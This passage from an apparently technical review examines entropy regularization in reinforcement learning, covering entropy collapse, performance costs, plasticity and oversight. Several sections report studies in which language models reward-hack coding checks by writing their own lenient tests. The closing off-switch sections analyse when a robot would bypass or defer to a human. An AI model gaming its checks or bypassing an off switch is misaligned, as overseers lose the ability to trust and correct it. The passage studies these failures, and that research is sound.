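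Cui and colleagues tried a plain entropy bonus with four weights. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not improve accuracy over the other methods. The narrow range is unsurprising because most possible outputs are nonsense, and a strong bonus favours them too. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilized entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

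Their own methods target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov drops the updates for 0.02% of tokens, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Over seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov raised the average score from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. With Clip-Higher, the two models averaged 38.8% and 47.2%.

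Jin and colleagues instead multiply the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a factor between 0 and 1, lowering the factor by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 nats and raising it by 0.05 otherwise. They compared this method with others on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same five benchmarks. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
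|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Entropy bonus with a target of 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Entropy bonus with a target of 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Reweighting with a target of 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

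Average accuracy varies by less than 3 points, and one of the collapsed runs has the second-highest score. That run added an entropy term to the advantage, similar to the one in *Reasoning with Exploration*. This term probably failed to prevent collapse because it gave extra credit to tokens the model had already written, which reinforced them.

The benefit is clearer in the last column, where the two collapsed runs solved the fewest problems at least once. Higher entropy therefore seems to preserve a wider range of solutions even when it doesn't improve the typical answer. Park and colleagues found the same when they removed the upper clipping limit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed (38.0% and 38.2%).

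Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, make each clipping threshold depend on the token's current probability, with a wide limit for unlikely tokens and a narrow one for likely tokens. Varying the upper threshold this way raises entropy, and varying the lower one reduces it. They combine the two methods into three schedules. The first raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second half. The second lets entropy fall, then raises it, then lowers it again. The third lets entropy oscillate between a floor, set at 20% of the initial entropy, and a ceiling that gradually falls to the floor value.

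The table gives average accuracy over their six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| Entropy bonus | 50.4% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Higher | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| Rise, then fall | 56.1% | 47.4% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 53.9% | 47.9% |
| Oscillating decline | 55.1% | 48.4% |

The new schedules do well on the first model, but on the second the best of them beats Clip-Higher by only 0.6 points. The ranking of methods also changes between papers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Clip-Higher scored 2.2 points above GRPO in this comparison but 1.0 below it in the one by Jin and colleagues, although both used the DAPO mathematics problems for training. I would not choose between these methods based on average accuracy.

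For proxies, it matters more whether a method can hold entropy at a chosen level for as long as a correction might be needed. Entropy bonuses and reweighting can both do this when they have a target. Clip-Higher raises entropy but doesn't control the level it reaches. The three schedules by Chen and colleagues all reduce entropy late in training, which makes sense if the checker is sound but removes the protection against proxies if it isn't.

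### Overconfidence after collapse

Entropy collapse also makes a model's confidence less informative about whether its answers are correct. Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to its correct and incorrect answers. Before GRPO training, correct answers generally had higher probabilities. After training, the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers had risen, and the gap between them had narrowed.

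They then varied the entropy weight. A negative weight of −0.001, which speeds up the collapse, made the overconfidence worse. Weights of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced it, and the larger weight reduced it more. Because the researchers changed the weight deliberately, this is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from plots of log-probabilities for one model, not from a standard calibration score. Still, it means a designer should not take a collapsed model's confidence as evidence that it has learned the right thing.

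### Entropy and the onset of reward hacking

When a program checks the answers, reward hacking means passing the check without solving the problem. More exploration makes the model more likely to find an exploit, but also more likely to find real solutions that compete with it. The evidence on which effect is larger is indirect, because the relevant experiments changed something other than the entropy weight.

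*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models could cheat on programming problems, usually by writing their own lenient tests. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated. Sampling more answers per prompt could make the onset earlier, presumably because the model found the exploit sooner. If one answer in 1,000 uses the exploit, a group of 16 contains it 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 6.2% of the time. An entropy term that made the exploit four times as likely would also raise the figure for a group of 16 to 6.2%.

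How strongly GRPO reinforces a cheating answer depends on how many other answers in its group pass. If one answer in a group of 64 passes by cheating, its advantage is 7.9 when all the others fail, but only about 1 when 32 of them pass honestly. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems, where correct answers are rare, are left for late in training. By the same reasoning, extra entropy is most likely to hasten hacking on problems the model can't yet solve, and most likely to delay it where a little more exploration would find correct answers.

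The exploit's initial frequency also affects the outcome but doesn't determine it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when the initial share of hacks was 0.5, the checker accepted more and more answers while correctness fell throughout. When the initial share was 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose over the recorded period. But Deng and colleagues found cases in which a policy that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the onset.

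Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Pessimism's Paradox*, that low-entropy policies hack sooner. They trained a model with three strengths of KL penalty, then trained each version further against a learned reward. The version with the strongest penalty hacked earliest and most. But the experiment gives little support to the claim about entropy, because the three versions started with nearly identical entropies, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the one that hacked most gained entropy during the later training. Their theoretical argument also works against the claim, since it relies on a formula in which a stronger penalty raises entropy.

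*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) varied randomness more directly, by changing the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 and the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 16. Performance fell to a similar level in every case. A KL penalty slowed the loss of entropy and made the decline in performance milder but didn't prevent it. The reward came from internal signals such as the model's own certainty, not from a checker, so a model could exploit it by becoming less random, and extra exploration was unlikely to fix that problem.

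Even a model that almost always cheats in training may not be hard to correct. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two models with an extra sentence in the prompt hinting that the test would pass, and both exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time. The cheating almost disappeared when the sentence was removed at test time. Measuring entropy only on the training prompts would have made both models look firmly committed to the exploit.

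A direct test would vary the entropy weight and record the onset of hacking, but it would need many runs. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a training recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, they were off by 24% on average. A modest effect of entropy would be undetectable with so few runs. Changing the order of the problems had a much larger effect. The four orders they selected with a simulator delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard ones, and slightly improved honest accuracy. For now, a designer who wants to delay hacking has better evidence for reordering the problems than for changing the entropy weight.

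## What entropy costs in performance

An entropy term changes the policy that training aims for. If the reward is right, even a perfectly trained agent therefore earns less of it than it could. The loss is often small when the agent has few actions to choose from and the temperature is low. In tasks that demand precise control, the loss can be large enough to reverse the agent's preferences.

### A limit on the loss

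The earlier limit on the loss for a single decision, τ times the policy's entropy, extends to a whole task. With N actions, entropy can't exceed log N at any step, and the discount weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). Therefore, as Cen and Chi note,

return of the regularized policy ≥ best return − τ log N / (1 − γ).

With τ = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1.39. This is small if the agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step, since the best return is then 100. But if the task has a single reward of 1 at the end, the bound is useless because even a policy that never earns the reward satisfies it.

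The actual loss is often much smaller. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that as τ falls, the loss eventually shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action in a state and a worse one. For a single choice between two actions with a gap of 0.1, the exact figures are:

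| τ | Limit on the loss | Actual loss | Probability of the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.027 | 27% |
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.0007 | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.000005 | 0.005% |

In longer tasks, τ may have to be very small before the exponential dominates, because it is multiplied by a factor that grows as τ falls. In the example with four actions, γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 and a single best action in each state, that factor outweighs the exponential in the upper bound until τ is below about 0.00008. At ordinary temperatures, a designer can use the simpler limit instead.

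The last column matters most for proxies. The actual loss is just the probability of the worse action times the gap, so an entropy term costs almost nothing only when the agent has almost stopped trying the alternative. A designer who wants a neglected action to keep a 10% share, in case it turns out to be the right one, gives up 10% of the gap at every such decision if the reward was right all along. (Lowering τ to zero by the end of training removes the loss, along with most of the protection.)

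### When success takes precision

The argument behind the limit can fail with continuous actions because it relies on the best policy having an entropy of at least zero. The entropy of a continuous policy can be negative, and it falls without bound as the policy becomes more precise.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) uses a toy problem to show how entropy regularization can hurt performance. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The best policy is to go to the good state and then pick a number close to zero.

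With τ = 1, the soft values of the two states are

good: log( 0.2 · e¹ + 1.8 · e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.609
bad: log( 2 · e⁻¹ ) = −0.307

where 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the ranges of actions. Discounting by 0.99 gives −0.603 and −0.304 at the first choice, the figures that Zhang and colleagues report. The bad state is worth more because the agent can act completely at random there without losing any reward. By the Boltzmann formula, the optimal regularized policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time.

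The next table extends the calculation to other temperatures, and to an entropy bonus that leaves future entropy out of the return:

| τ | Bad state, entropy in the return | Bad state, entropy bonus only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 57% | 12% |

When entropy counts as reward, the agent prefers the good state only at temperatures below τ = 2/log 10, or about 0.87. With the bonus alone, it does so below about 4.7. Replacing the entropy reward with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy would not help, because the change subtracts the same constant from both branches.

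In practice the result was worse than 57%. Zhang and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic with a Gaussian policy. The policy's single peak settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state, so almost every episode ended in failure. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, settled on the correct range.

The agent had explored enough to identify the better branch. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second critic whose values excluded entropy, and it assigned higher values to the actions leading to the good state. More training or more data would not have changed the agent's choice, because its policy was already close to the one that maximizes the entropy-regularized objective.

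A simple rule follows from the toy problem. Suppose only a fraction f of the available actions succeed in some state and the rest are disastrous, while in an alternative state every action does equally well. Entropy in the return then counts against the precise option by

τ log(1/f).

The agent prefers the alternative unless the precise option is better by more than the handicap. For the toy problem, f is 0.1 and the handicap is 2.3τ. The handicap adds up over steps and action dimensions. If an aircraft has four rotors and each must stay within a tenth of its range, f is 0.0001 and the handicap is 9.2τ per step. Over 20 such steps at τ = 0.2, it totals about 37 (ignoring discounting), which could easily outweigh the task reward.

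The same rule applies when the reward is faulty, where it can help or hurt the designer. An entropy term makes an exploit less attractive if the exploit depends on a precise sequence of actions. But many proxies are easier to pursue than the real goal. Staying near the top of a ladder, for example, probably tolerates more random movement than crossing it to fetch a key. Counting entropy as reward then adds to the proxy's advantage. Before using the maximum-entropy form against proxies, a designer should ask whether the intended behaviour or the likely exploit needs more precision.

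### How bad the optimum can get

Zhang and colleagues generalized the toy problem. They start with any task with continuous actions and choose a state where they want to mislead the agent. They insert a new state between that state and each state that can follow it. In the inserted state, one range of actions leads to the original next state, and another ends the episode with a reward they choose.

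If the two ranges have widths w₁ and w₂ and lead to values Q₁ and Q₂, the inserted state has a soft value of

V = τ log( w₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/τ) ).

Adjusting the widths and the final reward can give V any value. Since the regularized policy depends only on these soft values, Zhang and colleagues can make it follow any distribution at the chosen state. They can do this without changing that state's own soft value, so the policy elsewhere stays the same. With a suitable reward for continuing, the policy that maximizes ordinary return also stays the same. Repeating the construction at every state gives a task in which the regularized optimum does as badly as the worst policy for the original task, while the best achievable return is unchanged.

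Like the toy result, the theorem describes the policy that successful training reaches. It doesn't contradict the limit of τ log N/(1 − γ), which applies when the number of actions is fixed. The construction can make the successful range as narrow as necessary.

How narrow that range must be depends on the temperature. Suppose one branch is worth 1 and the other 0, and we want the regularized policy to choose the worse branch 99% of the time. We can add a state to the better branch only, where most actions are disastrous. The actions that avoid disaster must then make up about 1 in 270 at τ = 1, or about 1 in 2.2 million at τ = 0.1. An agent would be unlikely to find a range that narrow by trial and error under any objective. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but at low temperatures the extreme cases look contrived. The practical danger is in tasks that require many moderately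 precise steps in a row.

### Evidence from control tasks

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. Soft Actor-Critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and walking with a four-legged robot. It did better on Acrobot (the two-jointed arm, here with continuous torque), on Obstacle2D, where an agent must get around a wall, and on the one-legged Hopper.

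PPO and Soft Actor-Critic differ in much more than entropy, so their scores alone don't show what caused the difference in performance. Comparing critics gives better evidence. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the critic that included future entropy gave higher values to steering further away. A critic trained on the same data without entropy gave higher values to a small range of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO had also learned to do. Once the vehicle is far off the path, all actions do about equally badly, so acting randomly there loses little return and adds entropy reward. The quadrotor showed the same pattern in a state where it needed more thrust from one rotor.

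The researchers then changed the algorithm. In each state, it compares the two critics' values for a sample of actions. If they differ too much, it updates the policy with the critic that ignores future entropy. Otherwise it uses the usual one. Average returns were as follows, with less negative numbers better in the first two rows:

| Task | Fixed τ of 0.2 | Automatic τ | State-by-state adjustment |
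|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 | −1,552 | −1,250 |
| Quadrotor | −475 | −667 | −248 |
| Hopper | 3,484 | 2,572 | 3,285 |

The adjusted agents corrected most of the visible mistakes in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, and the same adjustment improved soft Q-learning on both. The vehicle results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 637 to 868), so the size of that improvement is uncertain. Automatic tuning did not reliably help. It applies one temperature to every state, but the problem arises in the few states where precision matters.

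The adjusted algorithm keeps the entropy of the current action in its policy update, so it in effect applies the remedy that Yu and colleagues recommend, but only where the critics disagree. Zhang and colleagues don't offer it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics properly becomes unrealistic when actions have many dimensions. A second critic can still be used as a diagnostic, though, and takes fairly little extra compute. If the two critics rate different actions highest in an important state, the entropy term is influencing what the agent pursues there. The second critic still relies on the training reward, so it can't reveal a mistake in that reward.

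In the tasks where Soft Actor-Critic did better, the same distortion that drew the vehicle off its path kept the agents from committing too early. In Obstacle2D, the agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, which draws it towards the wall. PPO's policy settled in front of the wall, and its spread shrank until it no longer tried going around. Soft Actor-Critic got past the wall. In Hopper, entropy pushed the agent towards a risky forward lean. The other critic gave the lean a lower value at that stage of training, but it led to better movement later.

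Other benchmarks also favour entropy. In a comparison by Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, Soft Actor-Critic beat PPO on three of four simulated robots:

| Algorithm | Humanoid | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | 9,336 | 6,427 | 2,483 | 6,201 |
| TD3 (no entropy term) | 5,632 | 6,184 | 3,569 | 5,238 |
| PPO | 6,869 | 6,157 | 2,647 | 4,832 |

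TD3 is the closer comparison because it also learns from stored experience. The Hopper result is in the opposite direction from the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that settings and random seeds matter as much there as the task does. These results don't support a general ranking of methods with and without entropy, so a designer has to test both on the task at hand.

### Costs during learning

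Entropy can also slow learning without changing the best policy. When an algorithm adjusts τ during training, the entropy part of the return changes with it, so the critic has to learn values that change even if the reward and the policy stay the same.

Yu and colleagues saw signs of this in tasks that can't end early, so the agent can't gain entropy by prolonging the episode. When a simulated arm had to push a box to a target, standard Soft Actor-Critic did much worse than the version without entropy in the return. Subtracting the average entropy reward closed the gap, so the moving average was probably the cause. In a pick-and-place task, the same change closed only part of the gap, and the remaining differences in entropy between states also seem to have distracted the agent from the task.

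A similar problem appeared in tasks with a safety constraint, where a robot had to reach goals while breaking a rule no more than once in 2,000 steps. In the two tasks that involved pushing an object, standard Soft Actor-Critic still had trouble meeting this limit after 5 million steps, while both modified versions met it. A designer who combines an entropy reward with a safety constraint should therefore check the constraint separately from the return.

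Zhan and colleagues train one critic for reward and another for future entropy, and combine them only when updating the policy, so neither critic's target depends on τ. They also set a target for entropy over the whole episode, which lets the agent act precisely in some states and more randomly in others. These changes raised the return of a strong Soft Actor-Critic variant from 10,829 to 12,542 on Humanoid and from 6,424 to 7,780 on Walker2d. For these two robots, which fall over easily, the researchers had to set a much lower entropy target than for the others.

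*Maximum Entropy SoftMax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2025) also estimates the two parts separately. Choe and Kim report that adding entropy to the return this way improved PPO's performance and generalization in various environments. Some of the harm in earlier experiments may therefore come from how algorithms estimate the entropy reward. But separate estimates don't remove the bias in the toy problem, because the policy still maximizes the same sum.

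### Long answers and large vocabularies

For language models, the possible loss grows with the length of the answer. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound on the shortfall in reward that includes the term

τ · ( T log N − log M ),

where T is the maximum length in tokens, N is the size of the vocabulary and M is the number of optimal answers. Take answers of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 100 good choices at every position. The bracket is then about 6,900 nats. Even at τ = 0.001, this term allows a loss of 6.9, although a correct answer might earn a reward of only 1. To bring it down to 0.1, τ would have to be about 0.000014. This is a limit and not a prediction, but it shows why a temperature that is harmless in a game with four actions may not be harmless here.

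Shen tested how the rarity of good answers affects entropy regularization, using an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. Entropy regularization improved on training without it when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but did not help when 5 or fewer were.

*TRE* (2026) adds that small errors compound. If entropy regularization gives nonsensical tokens a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance. A model that can correct its mistakes would lose less performance than these figures suggest.

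Shen's remedy is to calculate entropy only over the tokens to which the model already gives the highest probability, and to adjust the weight automatically. In the artificial problem, this restricted entropy helped even when optimal actions were very rare, and the full method beat the baselines on mathematics benchmarks. But it reduces the performance loss by giving no support to the least likely tokens, so it won't bring back the right behaviour if that has already become very unlikely. It can preserve variety among plausible answers, which makes it better suited to delaying commitment than to undoing it.

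### Entropy as a goal in its own right

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, trained agents without a task reward, which shows what behaviour the entropy term encourages by itself. The agents' only reward was the entropy of their future actions and, in some versions, of the states that followed.

In one experiment, an agent moved around four rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step used a unit of energy, and the agent could not move once it ran out. It received no reward for eating, but it kept itself fed and visited all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no randomness, because running out would have ended its chances to act randomly. A second agent, which was rewarded for food, spent most of its time near one source.

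So an agent that maximizes future entropy can pursue resources, avoid states where it has no more choices, and act with precision when that protects its later freedom to act, rather than simply behaving at random. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes the same tendency to avoid terminal states. These agents had no other reward. A small entropy term added to a strong task reward will usually have much less influence, but in the same direction. That influence can still be enough to change behaviour, as it was for the walking robot that did the splits to prolong its episodes.

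An entropy reward is also a proxy by the definition used for reward hacking. The designer adds entropy to help get the task done, but training optimizes the sum of task reward and entropy. In the toy problem with τ = 1, a policy that always goes to the good state and succeeds scores at most −0.60 on that sum, while the policy that maximizes the sum scores 0.25 and fails more often than it succeeds.

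The form of the entropy term determines which unintended goals it creates. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a KL penalty towards a uniform policy removes the preference for states with more actions. In the earlier example with ten equivalent buttons on the left and one on the right, the agent would go each way half the time instead of going left ten times out of eleven. The penalty still favours states where the agent can act randomly without losing much reward over states that require precision. An entropy bonus that is left out of the return removes both preferences, but it still makes the agent less precise in its current state, which can lower the value of a state where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

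## What randomness does to control and oversight

An agent that acts partly at random is harder to predict, and given enough steps it will try most of the things it can do, but people can often retrain it faster. An entropy term doesn't make the agent let people correct it while it is running.

### Small chances add up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step. It gets through 100 steps without one with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. Testers have the opposite problem, because they need many samples to see a rare action at all. For a 95% chance of seeing an action with probability p at least once, they need

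n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

samples from the same state.

| Chance per step | Chance of at least one in 100 steps | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

Detecting an improvement takes even more samples. Testers need about 4,700 from each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a change has halved a 1% rate.

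If the agent has only a few actions, testers can read each action's probability directly from the policy network instead of sampling. That doesn't work for a language model's answers, because a harmful answer can be worded in too many ways for testers to add up all the probabilities.

Randomness also makes it harder to tell which goal an agent prefers. Testers need about a dozen tests to distinguish its preference from chance if it goes to the coin rather than the wall 88% of the time, but about 780 if it does so 55% of the time.

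Testers can also use randomness to their advantage by raising the sampling temperature only during tests. If an agent chooses between two actions with odds of 9,999 to 1, quadrupling the temperature changes the odds to 10 to 1, and about 32 samples, instead of 29,956, are then enough to reveal the rare action. When the agent has more actions to choose from, the higher temperature also produces many pointless ones that testers have to sort through.

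A designer who already knows that an action is harmful can remove it from the set of available actions. If the designer relies on the reward instead, then at temperature τ the action must be worth at least 9.2τ less than a single alternative to keep its probability below 0.01%. Neither method helps with harmful actions that nobody thought of.

### Taking the most likely action

The simplest way to remove the randomness is to have the deployed agent always take its most probable action. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that developers often do this, since under standard assumptions at least one optimal policy is deterministic. An agent that would have taken a harmful action 1% of the time in some state then never takes it there. But an agent that would have picked the proxy 51% of the time and the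 intended goal 49% of the time now picks the proxy every time.

The deployed policy also loses the reward-robustness guarantees, and it may visit different states from the policy that was trained. Comparisons between training methods can change too. Earlier researchers scored policies with sampled actions on a simulated four-legged robot and found that a method called continual backpropagation did best. When Grieco and colleagues scored the most likely actions instead, continual backpropagation earned about 20% less reward than the two alternatives they tested.

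An agent that can't observe the full state may need randomness. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues point out that in this case the best random policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. For example, two rooms might look identical to the agent, but one has its exit on the left and the other on the right. A memoryless agent that always goes left never gets out of the second room, while one that picks left or right with equal probability gets out of either room in two attempts on average.

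A language model that takes the most likely token at every position doesn't always produce its most likely answer. Suppose that when a model samples its answers, 60% begin with "The" and are split equally among three different answers, while the other 40% begin with "I" and are all the same. The most likely answer begins with "I", but a model that takes the most likely token always starts with "The" and gives an answer that it would give only 20% of the time when sampling.

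Lowering the sampling temperature is a compromise. Halving it squares the odds between any two actions, so odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a safe action over a harmful one become 9,801 to 1. The chance of at least one harmful action in 100 steps then falls from 63% to about 1%. Whichever option the designer chooses, the final tests should use the same sampling method as the deployed agent.

### Whether the network can still learn

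Entropy regularization keeps a policy trying alternative actions, which can greatly reduce the training needed to correct it, as the two-action example showed. But that calculation assumed that the policy could learn as well after long training as at the start. Neural networks often learn less well after long training, a problem known as *loss of plasticity*. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it as how much worse the old network ends up than a newly initialized one when both are trained on the same new task.

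This can happen even when the agent explores enough, as with the failing robot in the 2022 experiments on *primacy bias*, the tendency to overfit early experience. In another of those experiments, Nikishin and colleagues used a sparse reward to train an agent to swing up and balance a pole. The agent made no progress, although it reached the goal in about 2% of its stored attempts. With periodic resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. The researchers concluded that resets had fixed a problem of optimization rather than exploration. More random actions would have given this agent more of the evidence it was already failing to use.

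Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found the same kind of failure over longer training. They used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change, then got worse with each new surface. When the friction stayed constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million it was failing in every episode. Most of the units in its network had become dormant.

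Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, puts randomness into the network's weights instead of its actions. It occasionally replaces one of the least-used units with a new random one, whose outgoing connections start at zero so that the network's behaviour doesn't change immediately. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, this kept the robot learning. They also found loss of plasticity in image classifiers, which take no actions, so a lack of action entropy can't be the only cause.

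It may be an important cause in some agents, though. Grieco and colleagues studied PPO with Gaussian policies, whose actions vary around a mean μ with a standard deviation of σ. The gradient for the mean contains the factor (a − μ)/σ², where a is the action taken. Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient grows roughly as 1/σ. The curvature of the training objective grows as 1/σ². If σ shrinks from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times larger and the curvature about 100 times larger, so a step size that worked before can now make the policy much worse. By contrast, a softmax policy's updates shrink as it becomes deterministic.

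Grieco and colleagues then repeated the experiment with changing friction. Performance collapsed along with σ, and the weight penalty that prevented the collapse also kept σ higher. To find out whether the penalty itself or the higher σ mattered, they trained ordinary PPO without the penalty but set σ to the values from the penalized run. This agent did about as well as the penalized one. When they let σ shrink and reduced the learning rate to match, the robot avoided the collapse but earned only about half as much. They conclude that σ fully explains the success of several existing remedies. That seems too strong for a result from one benchmark, but it is good evidence that keeping actions varied can keep this kind of agent trainable.

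They also tested a correction more directly. They trained a seven-joint robot arm to reach targets, locked its first joint, and trained it further with different entropy weights. In another condition, they reset σ to its initial value of 1 when they locked the joint. In simulation, both a larger entropy weight and the reset helped the arm adapt, and the reset had solved the task after 100 iterations. They then ran one policy from each condition at that point on a real arm, with 50 targets. The score combines errors in position and orientation, and higher is better:

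| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No entropy term | −0.013 |
| Entropy weight of 0.001 | −0.012 |
| Entropy weight of 0.01 | −0.009 |
| σ reset to 1 | 0.045 |

An entropy term widens the policy gradually, while a reset widens it at once. For a softmax policy, a designer could get an effect similar to a reset by dividing all the action scores by a constant. In the two-action example without entropy, dividing a score difference of 10 by five just before the correction would shorten the correction from about 11,000 units of time to about 6. This might have fewer drawbacks than keeping the temperature high throughout training, provided that the network can still learn.

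The entropy weight can also rise automatically when something changes. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, raise it when the critic's prediction errors grow, which suggests that the environment or the goal has changed. Averaged over 12 tasks, this reduced the time Soft Actor-Critic needed to recover from abrupt changes from 14.0% of training to 7.7%. For PPO, the figure fell from 12.1% to 8.4%. Their theory gives the cost of an entropy weight λ in each round as

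C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ,

where ξ is the size of the change and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The best weight is therefore proportional to √ξ, so a change four times as large calls for twice the weight.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory here. The first term in the derivation comes from the learning rate, which the theorem assumes rises in proportion to λ, so the proof doesn't show that entropy alone speeds up recovery. The experiments changed only the entropy weight. However, Soft Actor-Critic also did 13% to 24% better with the new schedule when nothing changed, so some of the gain may come from a better choice of weight in general. The method also raises the entropy weight only when the critic's predictions become inaccurate. If an agent pursues a proxy and nobody changes the reward, those predictions stay accurate and the weight stays low.

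More randomness doesn't reliably protect plasticity either. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations or actions of Soft Actor-Critic agents, which already had an entropy term. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks and slow it on easier ones. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and it helped more as observation noise increased, but not as action noise increased. In the most difficult settings, the main problem was that the critic's estimates diverged.

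A designer who expects to make late corrections should test for plasticity separately by also training a fresh network on the corrected task. Passing this test doesn't show that the old goal is gone. Brown and Young's agents learned their second goal but still valued features of the first.

### Accepting correction

How easily people can retrain a policy is separate from whether the agent accepts correction while it runs, for example by leaving its off switch alone. An agent might prevent people from updating its policy even if a few updates would be enough to change it. Another agent might always defer to people but have lost the ability to learn.

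*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to maximize value for a human, but it may be unsure what the human values. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth zero, and a rational human allows the plan only if its value U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U], the expected value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off.

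The next table shows two beliefs with the same average value. In the last column, the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Robot's belief about the plan | Act at once | Wait, perfect human | Wait, fallible human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly worth 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 80% chance of +1, 20% chance of −2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting and bypasses the human if it expects any mistakes. The uncertain robot prefers to wait unless the human errs more than a third of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates a preference. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

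When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that its incentive to wait equals

(variance of the belief) × (human's responsiveness) − |average U| × (chance of being overruled).

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow a plan as its value increases. If the human presses the switch at random, responsiveness is zero and the robot has no positive incentive to wait. The robot therefore has such an incentive only if it is uncertain about the goal and has reason to treat the human's decision as evidence about it.

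A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from. In the model, the robot learns only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### Why action entropy doesn't supply this

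An entropy term makes the robot wait more often without giving it a reason to. If the certain robot with the fallible human chooses by the Boltzmann formula with τ = 0.1, it waits 40% of the time. It would wait exactly as often if the human ignored the plan and pressed the switch at random 10% of the time.

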